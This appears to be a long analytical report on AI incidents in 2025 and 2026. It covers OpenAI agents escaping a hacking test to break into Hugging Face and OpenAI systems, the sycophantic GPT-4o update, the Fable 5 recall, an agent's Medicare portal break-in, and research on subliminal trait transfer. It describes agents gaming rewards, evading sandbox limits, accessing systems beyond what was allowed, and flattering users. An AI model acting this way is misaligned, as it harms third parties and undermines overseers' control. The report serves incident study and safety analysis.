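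The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The response was quick by most companies' standards but too slow for these agents, which had gone from one Hugging Face machine to several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

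When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long even if the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone.

Hugging Face also published details sooner than OpenAI did. By the end of July, it had released a 23-page report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full account followed four weeks later. Investigations take time, but during those weeks other companies running similar tests had to learn mostly from Hugging Face.

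### Why the repair did not last

OpenAI repaired the software service in July, but it did not change the model that had learned to misuse it. In May and June, the company had begun training several research models by reinforcement learning, including the one that later drove the attack. While that model was in training, agents could already get around the restrictions on contact and internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents that found a new way out on 8 July had been trained during that period.

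Some of the training also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received a high reward. In another, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and again earned a reward. Each reward makes a model more likely to act the same way when it next gets stuck.

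OpenAI looked back over one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An assurance failure can therefore continue to have effects after its cause is fixed. The evidence that the environment was secure had stopped being valid in May, and OpenAI went on training a model there, so closing the hole in July came too late to undo what the model had learned.

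It is less certain how much of the attack this explains. OpenAI says the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed", and it has not reported training a second model without the fault for comparison. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, though in far smaller numbers.

The test is another likely cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. ExploitGym's developers had already said that some tasks might be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues cite the developers' estimate of 30–40%. The trouble in May had also begun with tasks that agents could not complete. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a workaround, and training may have taught it that workarounds are rewarded, so the two explanations are compatible.

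OpenAI also found that agents strayed further the longer they worked. It had built the research model to be persistent. To measure the most its models could do, it had also let some agents work far longer than any customer could. Customers normally want agents to be persistent, but on a task with no solution, persistence led agents to keep trying things until they reached somebody else's computers.

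On 19 July, a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control, without having to discover the weakness itself. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one still running. By then it had also stopped training models derived from the research model, which could have inherited the same behaviour.

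### Staff who had asked for more monitoring

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about the tests months before the attack. According to the passages quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the employees wrote in emails that they worried OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures as a result of their warnings.

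A fuller summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that other staff had raised concerns over several months and felt the company either ignored them or acted too slowly. It also reports the response of OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster.

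This warning matters more than most because the employees had apparently complained about the same kind of monitoring gap that OpenAI later found. OpenAI's monitors had not been running on the tests behind the attack, and the company found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The employees were right that nobody was watching closely enough, whether or not they foresaw an attack on another company.

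The executives' answer is also better evidence of production pressure at an AI company than the AI race theory that Barkett and colleagues mostly relied on. By their account, staff who wanted more monitoring had to justify delaying a scheduled release.

The newspaper saw only some of the messages, and none are public. It is unclear which tests the employees meant, what they wanted the company to do, or how many other worries the same executives heard that month. The anonymous employees may also know only part of what happened after they wrote. The company's answer describes reporting channels in general and, at least as 凤凰网 reports it, does not address the emails.

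Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the emails show that OpenAI cannot be trusted and that its managers should be replaced. He compares the case with the Ford Pinto. But Ford's executives had estimated how many deaths a redesign would prevent, and nothing published so far shows that OpenAI's executives expected their agents to attack anyone. They may have thought the tests were well enough contained. If so, the case is closer to Vaughan's account of Challenger as a mistake than to a deliberate gamble, and replacing the managers would not by itself fix the problem.

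Outside security researchers describe a similar reluctance to listen. In July the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, at first belittled the effort in a shared chat channel, then apologised, and the company paid $6,500 for the finding. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation said their September report about a flaw affecting ChatGPT users made no progress until one of them contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. 凤凰网 presents both cases as part of a pattern. They show that warnings could be slow to reach the right people, but these warnings came from outsiders and concerned other systems, so they are weak evidence of what happened to the warnings about agents.

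### OpenAI's defence and the replies to it

OpenAI's main defence is that the tests left out safeguards that its customers get. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, because testers cannot measure how well a model attacks software if it refuses to. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Another safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

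This is a fair answer to a customer who wonders whether the same thing could happen in a product, but a weaker one to someone asking why the tests were unsafe. Measuring a model's full ability requires turning filters off, but it does not require leaving the tests unmonitored, because a monitor that only watches would not have lowered any scores. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but its monitoring did not cover ExploitGym.

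OpenAI says that its product filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but such filters are meant to stop hacking tasks, so they would probably also have flagged an agent doing the test honestly. For its review, the company used monitors that it had tuned after the attack to recognise this sort of behaviour, which makes it easier for them to find the attack in old records than to catch the next one. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers if it applied directly to them. The real figure could well be lower, since many agents joined only because others had, but one determined agent was enough to find the first way into Hugging Face.

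OpenAI's other argument, that the warnings are clearer in hindsight, has some merit. A reader who knows about 11 July will see the alert of 27 June as a turning point, but to the staff on call it was one alert from a test that was supposed to involve hacking. The technical report does not give the number of similar alerts that were not followed by an incident. Letting the test run was reasonable if there were hundreds of them, but is much harder to excuse if there were only three.

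Critics can reply that some of the warnings were recognisable without hindsight. The late-May team and the June responders recognised that agents were doing something unauthorised, and the two employees complained about monitoring in advance. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, told the New York Times that the company's security seemed very poor and its training practices careless, but added that its rivals were not much better.

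The company's changes suggest that it accepts part of this. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the work. On 27 June, the test could continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, those who want to continue have to make the case, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Whether the 30-minute rule would have stopped the test in June depends on whether anyone would have classed that alert as one of the most severe.

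Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the known escapes as accidents in the testing of experimental models. In an interview summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), he said they belonged to a single cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed procedures that the company has since dropped. If so, the danger was more contained than the later disclosures suggest. But OpenAI could not yet be confident that all the incidents belonged to that cluster. When Chen spoke, the company was still reviewing its logs back to January, and a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. It had also just reported that agents had got onto the internet again despite its new protections.

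### What the outside investigation could not examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for them to work on its premises for two days, but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, though most seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, and no outside group has published a closer look at the agents' behaviour.

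It contains very little about the warnings, however. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out everything in May and the alert on 19 July that finally revealed the problem. The alert of 27 June falls within those dates, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions were about the agents and the test, not what OpenAI's staff knew or why they let the test continue. The agreement also excluded the quality of the safeguards, of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs.

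OpenAI's training explanation also went unchecked. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say they disclosed every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of these removals concerned how the research model had been trained and used, which an outsider would need to know to judge OpenAI's account.

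The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. They warn that the model made mistakes, that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they cannot rule out that it deliberately deceived them. This is a small example of a common-cause failure, since a fault in the model could affect both the attack and the investigation. They did check samples by hand, and they could not have covered so much in six days without AI help.

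They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. As a result, nobody outside the company has published an independent account of what the late-May team did with its observation, why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June, or who approved the restart. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

According to The Decoder, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, to find out what drove the agents and how training had produced it. The Hugging Face investigation covered what drove the agents but excluded the role of training.

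OpenAI's relations with its outside investigators then came into dispute. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Korbak says a manager told him, but only verbally, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing and said that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

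Without the details, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The three also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR, but METR began its embedded work there in November. The effect on staff is harder to observe, because an employee who notices something odd in a test and keeps quiet leaves no record.

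## AI failures that reached users and governments

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and its main victim was another AI company. Three other failures in 2025 and 2026 reached the public and governments. An OpenAI update changed how ChatGPT talked to hundreds of millions of people. A US government order cut off all of Anthropic's customers from its two newest models in a single evening. An OpenAI agent broke into a government website in Australia whose operators had never chosen to use the agent.

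### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considers this a safety problem because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had not focused on.

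The company had checked the update in several ways. Its results on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. The small number of ChatGPT users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to it said it felt "slightly off".

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the company's published description of how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The staff who tried the model were more worried about its tone and style.

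The problem came from training, in which OpenAI rewards answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

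OpenAI concedes that its trial with users did not measure the right things. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably made the model sycophantic. A model that has learned to please people will do well on those ratings, so the trial's good result was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Like the testers, Roger Boisjoly had a worry he could not put into numbers the night before Challenger's launch. But "slightly off" is a much vaguer warning than his, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they said it about most updates, it was weak evidence of a problem with this one.

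By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had shown OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the sycophantic model for roughly three to five days, depending on when the update reached them. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many users received harmful answers or acted on them.

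The mistake spread quickly because so many people used one model, but for the same reason OpenAI could correct it quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, while Boeing's customers waited 20 months for the 737 MAX to return to service. The replacement did not help anyone who had already followed GPT-4o's advice.

OpenAI promised several changes to its review:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch.
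- It would block launches on the strength of testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good.
- It would test updates for sycophancy before release.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update early and report back.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

A sycophancy test should catch the same fault if it returns. The promise to act on testers' impressions could do more, because it also covers faults nobody has written a test for. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, since testers' doubts and decisions to postpone an update usually stay inside the company. The promise to announce updates is easier to check. OpenAI had thought the sycophantic update too subtle to announce, so users who noticed that ChatGPT had become oddly enthusiastic had little reason to suspect that the model had changed.

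### Two Anthropic models withdrawn in one evening

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave customers fairly detailed reasons to trust the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. The safeguards did substantially better than those of any previously released model, and no tester found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyberattack abilities. Anthropic had also warned that narrower bypasses existed and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to use monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study the attacks.

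The first public sign of trouble came from Amazon. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Amazon's researchers got the model to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reported this to senior officials on 11 June. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

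The next day, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model Fable 5 is built on. The order applied to foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and they stayed off until the government lifted the order. The United States had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

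Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It knew of no harm from a bypass of Fable 5. It argued that a government that recalled models on such grounds would halt nearly every new release in the industry, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

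The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the flaw, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of discussion, but a person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

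Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because Anthropic argued from what the bypass had produced so far, while the government worried about what it might produce next. An official told Axios that other models posed less risk because none was as capable as Mythos. The official had a point, since a demonstration that finds only minor flaws gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. But the order gave Anthropic no specific details, and the company says it received only verbal evidence. Readers judging whether the flaw justified a recall therefore have a technical argument from Anthropic, which had the most to lose, and almost nothing technical from the government.

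The order also came during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused terms allowing the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

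It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety assurance failed. The company had said that people would find narrow bypasses, and someone did. If the government was right that this bypass was dangerous, the assurance was wrong about how much harm a narrow bypass could do. If Anthropic was right, one safeguard failed in a way the company had already allowed for, and the recall was unnecessarily cautious.

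Customers lost access to Fable 5 either way. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to it, and apologised for the disruption but did not estimate its cost. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model when it went offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage somewhat. The recall also did far less damage than it would have after a year, because few customers can have built much around the model in three days.

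Customers had reasons to believe that Fable 5 was safe, but those reasons didn't guarantee that they could keep using it. A hospital might carefully examine a model's safety record and still have no plan for losing the model on a Friday evening. European politicians quickly noticed this risk. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Switching to a European supplier would protect a French hospital from an American export order, but not from a European recall or a fault in the model.

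### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a website with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a question about medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent used an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it broke into the Medicare website, where it retrieved public and non-public files and wrote a file to the server, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

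OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and that the government had since published it. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Marles was more worried that nobody had asked the agent to break in. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had been active on several Australian government websites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four systems they reached.

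Unlike the customers in the other two cases, Services Australia had not relied on OpenAI's model. It had no system card to read and no contract in which to ask for safeguards. Yet it still depended on OpenAI being right that an agent without the usual safeguards could safely do research on the open internet. The agency's own assurance was also wrong, because it assumed outsiders could not access the non-public part of the portal.

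The earliest sign was the agent's failed attempt to get data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, but apparently nobody at OpenAI or in the government noticed it. The table divides the time from the break-in to the public announcement by who knew. It uses Australian dates. (American accounts give 18 June for the break-in, which was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia.)

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
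|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI, whose security team had documented the break-in by 12 August |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and a growing number of officials |

OpenAI found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search the records of billions of earlier runs. It told Australia four weeks later. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had been checking the facts and establishing what information the agent had seen. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

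Services Australia could start protecting the portal once it knew where the weakness was, without a full investigation. Its own security team confirmed the weakness four days after first reading OpenAI's message. Checking first has some merit, since a false alarm about a health website would frighten many people.

The government was also slow. OpenAI's message arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after the message arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to the Guardian's reporting as summarised by Bot Mutiny.

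The most obvious effect of the delay was that the portal stayed vulnerable for longer. The weakness was still there when Services Australia's staff tested the portal on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. Anyone else who found it in that time could have done what the agent did, though there is no published report that anyone did. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same pace, staff would have confirmed the weakness about four weeks sooner. The government eventually closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

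Delay also left officials making decisions with poor information. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about AI agents that take actions nobody approved. Its example was an assistant that had tampered with a gym's booking system (ASD, 2026). A far better example would have been the agent that had broken into one of the government's own websites almost eight weeks earlier. Marles said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the break-in when they met in early September. Even after the email, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

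The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the break-in on 24 September and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised five days later and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government's inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were well designed for malicious hackers but not for a company's research agent that had entered systems it should not have. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. In November the government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's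 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

Companies usually write the reports on their own AI failures because they have the records. Nearly everything known about why the GPT-4o update went wrong comes from OpenAI. Anthropic supplied most of the technical detail about the Fable 5 bypass, and Australian officials needed OpenAI to explain what its agent had done on their own server.

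A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so its admission is good evidence that the failure happened. Its account of the cause and its assurances that no harm followed are weaker evidence, because it has reason to prefer a flattering account. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records, and the Australian government said much the same. This may well be right, but much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own review, and a review can also find no evidence because the records it relied on were incomplete.

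Companies also decide what counts as an incident. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the complaint about executives. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's defence that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The second point is fair, and it means that two companies with the same number of incidents could publish very different numbers of reports.

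Published incidents omit failures that nobody noticed and overrepresent conspicuous ones. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started flattering its users, and OpenAI responded within days. The Medicare break-in changed nothing that a visitor to the portal would see, and it might never have been discovered if the attack on Hugging Face had not prompted a search.

For the same reason, the number of reports is a poor measure of whether AI systems are becoming safer. Suppose a company's agents break into something 100 times a year. In the first year staff notice 5 of these, and in the second year, after a thorough search, they find 40. The company now reports eight times as many incidents, although its agents are behaving no worse. A rival that never searches would report no incidents and so appear safer than this company.

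Incident reports also can't show how often a warning sign is followed by harm, since they leave out updates that felt "slightly off" but caused no trouble. They are much better at showing how a failure unfolded, especially when someone outside the company also keeps records. In November, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator asked for them. Those documents provide the hour-by-hour account of the inbox and the evidence that officials worried OpenAI might announce the break-in before the government was ready.

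Public databases make known AI incidents easier to find and compare, but they cannot include incidents that the company has missed or kept to itself. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare case under 18 June, the day it happened in American time, but the entry is based on what officials and OpenAI disclosed in September.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the gaps in the country's rules. Verification and whistleblower protection would help with incidents that a company knows about but describes badly or not at all. Mandatory reporting would help too, but it could also make companies less willing to look for problems if each new finding brought bad publicity and possibly a recall. Ben Murphy of the Institute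 for Progress, a think tank, similarly worried that the Fable 5 order might discourage developers from being open with the government.

Even when a company is legally required to hand over its files, it can disclose only the incidents it has found. On 4 August 2026, American state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all its material on any earlier break-in by its models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). An OpenAI agent had been inside Australia's Medicare portal almost seven weeks earlier. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, so a complete and honest answer on the day the letter arrived would probably have omitted the Australian incident.

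## Experiments and measurements on how flaws spread between AI systems

Incident reports cover only flaws that somebody noticed. In an experiment, researchers can put a flaw into one model and look for it in others, so they also learn when it fails to spread. They can also give many models the same questions and count how often the models make the same mistake. Most of this research uses models far smaller than frontier models, and some of the flaws are artificial.

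### How one model becomes many

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts. A developer first trains a base model on vast amounts of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Few organisations can afford to repeat this, so most start from someone else's model.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, usually to get a cheaper model or to transfer a skill. A company can also build a product around a model without changing its weights, by adding its own instructions, filters and databases.

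*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public derivatives of four small open-weight models and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training.

### What fine-tuning does to safety training

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research from 2023 onwards reporting that a few training examples can weaken a model's protections even when they contain nothing harmful. Screening the examples for harmful content therefore doesn't prevent the damage.

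*SafeTune* (2026) measured the effect in 16 models, made by fine-tuning four small open-weight models on up to five kinds of data each: mathematics, code, general instructions, medicine and law. Fifteen of the 16 did worse than the original models on a combined score from seven tests of refusal. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the kind of data, and training on code made almost no difference to one model. A company therefore can't infer from the kind of data alone how much its fine-tuning has reduced safety.

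Results for medical models are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general counterparts and found no consistent difference. Seven of the 14 had fewer safety violations than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

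The two medical studies used different tests and models from different makers, some of whom may have added their own safety training. In the larger comparison, one model family was consistently safer than its general counterparts, while several others were less safe. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect in either direction, but they do show that fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety. Anyone who fine-tunes a model still has to test the result.

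### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can pass on a trait even when the training data seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They discarded every answer that was not a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 of the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction about owls. Training on the numbers raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% of the time to more than 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal showed no such change.

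The same method passed on dangerous behaviour. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had shown can make a model misbehave in many other ways. They had this teacher produce lists of numbers, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

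They then replaced the numbers with the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, which is closer to what companies train models on. They threw away more than half of this reasoning, including every wrong answer and anything that looked suspicious. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Some recommended murder, although nothing in the training data resembled such advice.

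The likely explanation is that teacher and student start with the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights in some direction. When the student learns to imitate the teacher, on any subject, its weights tend to shift partly in the same direction, and it picks up some of the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a very small training step. If Δ_T is the teacher's shift and Δ_S the student's, then Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The proof doesn't establish how strong the trait will be after a full training run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the student mainly learns a single direction in its internal activity that lines up with the teacher's.

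If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when teacher and student start from different base models. In these experiments it did, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. The effect also did not occur when Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's numbers into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them.

Even when teacher and student share a starting point, the effect varies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment on three small models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, inherited some traits very strongly. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, it named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But it became less likely to name elephants,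 dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect overall, and Ministral 8B, for unknown reasons, showed almost none.

Whether a student model shows an inherited trait can also depend on its standing instructions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the trait disappeared when these instructions differed between training and testing. This is partly reassuring, since a product usually has its own instructions, but a test under instructions that differ from those used in training could miss a trait that is still there.

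Using a different model family does not fully prevent transfer. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which biases passed between families such as Gemma and GPT. The training tasks were open-ended, such as answering questions concisely, and filters failed to remove the bias even when given a description of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise concludes that transfer is most consistent within one model but possible between models when the training questions are broad. The phantom-transfer paper also reports that fairly simple text analysis can identify the subject of the bias. This suggests that the text still contained traces of the bias, so the process may differ from the one that produces transfer through lists of numbers.

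Developers regularly train new models on the outputs of older ones, and the effect is strongest when both come from the same base, as they often do. OpenAI's decision to stop training models derived from the one that attacked Hugging Face was therefore sensible, even though nobody has shown that those models had inherited its behaviour. The experiments show that filtering the data is not enough to rule out inheritance. But they used strong traits that researchers had deliberately created, and much simpler training than a frontier developer's, so they don't establish how often inheritance happens in practice.

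A developer can test for a trait it already suspects. To find unknown traits, Egan and colleagues train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. They look for the most consistent change, because an inherited trait should appear with every dataset while useful skills vary. They amplify that change until the model mentions the trait in answers about other things, and then remove it. This worked for animal preferences with little loss of skill. However, the method always finds some change, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to judge what the change means.

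### Different models with the same mistakes

A company worried about one model's flaws can have a second model check that model's work, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models and reported that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

The 60% figure comes from 71 of the models, which answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. The 60% is therefore a share of the questions both models got wrong, not of all questions. Another 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. They agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13%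 by chance, which is a lower rate but a larger multiple of chance. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for people who oversee AI systems, repeats the 60% without either baseline.

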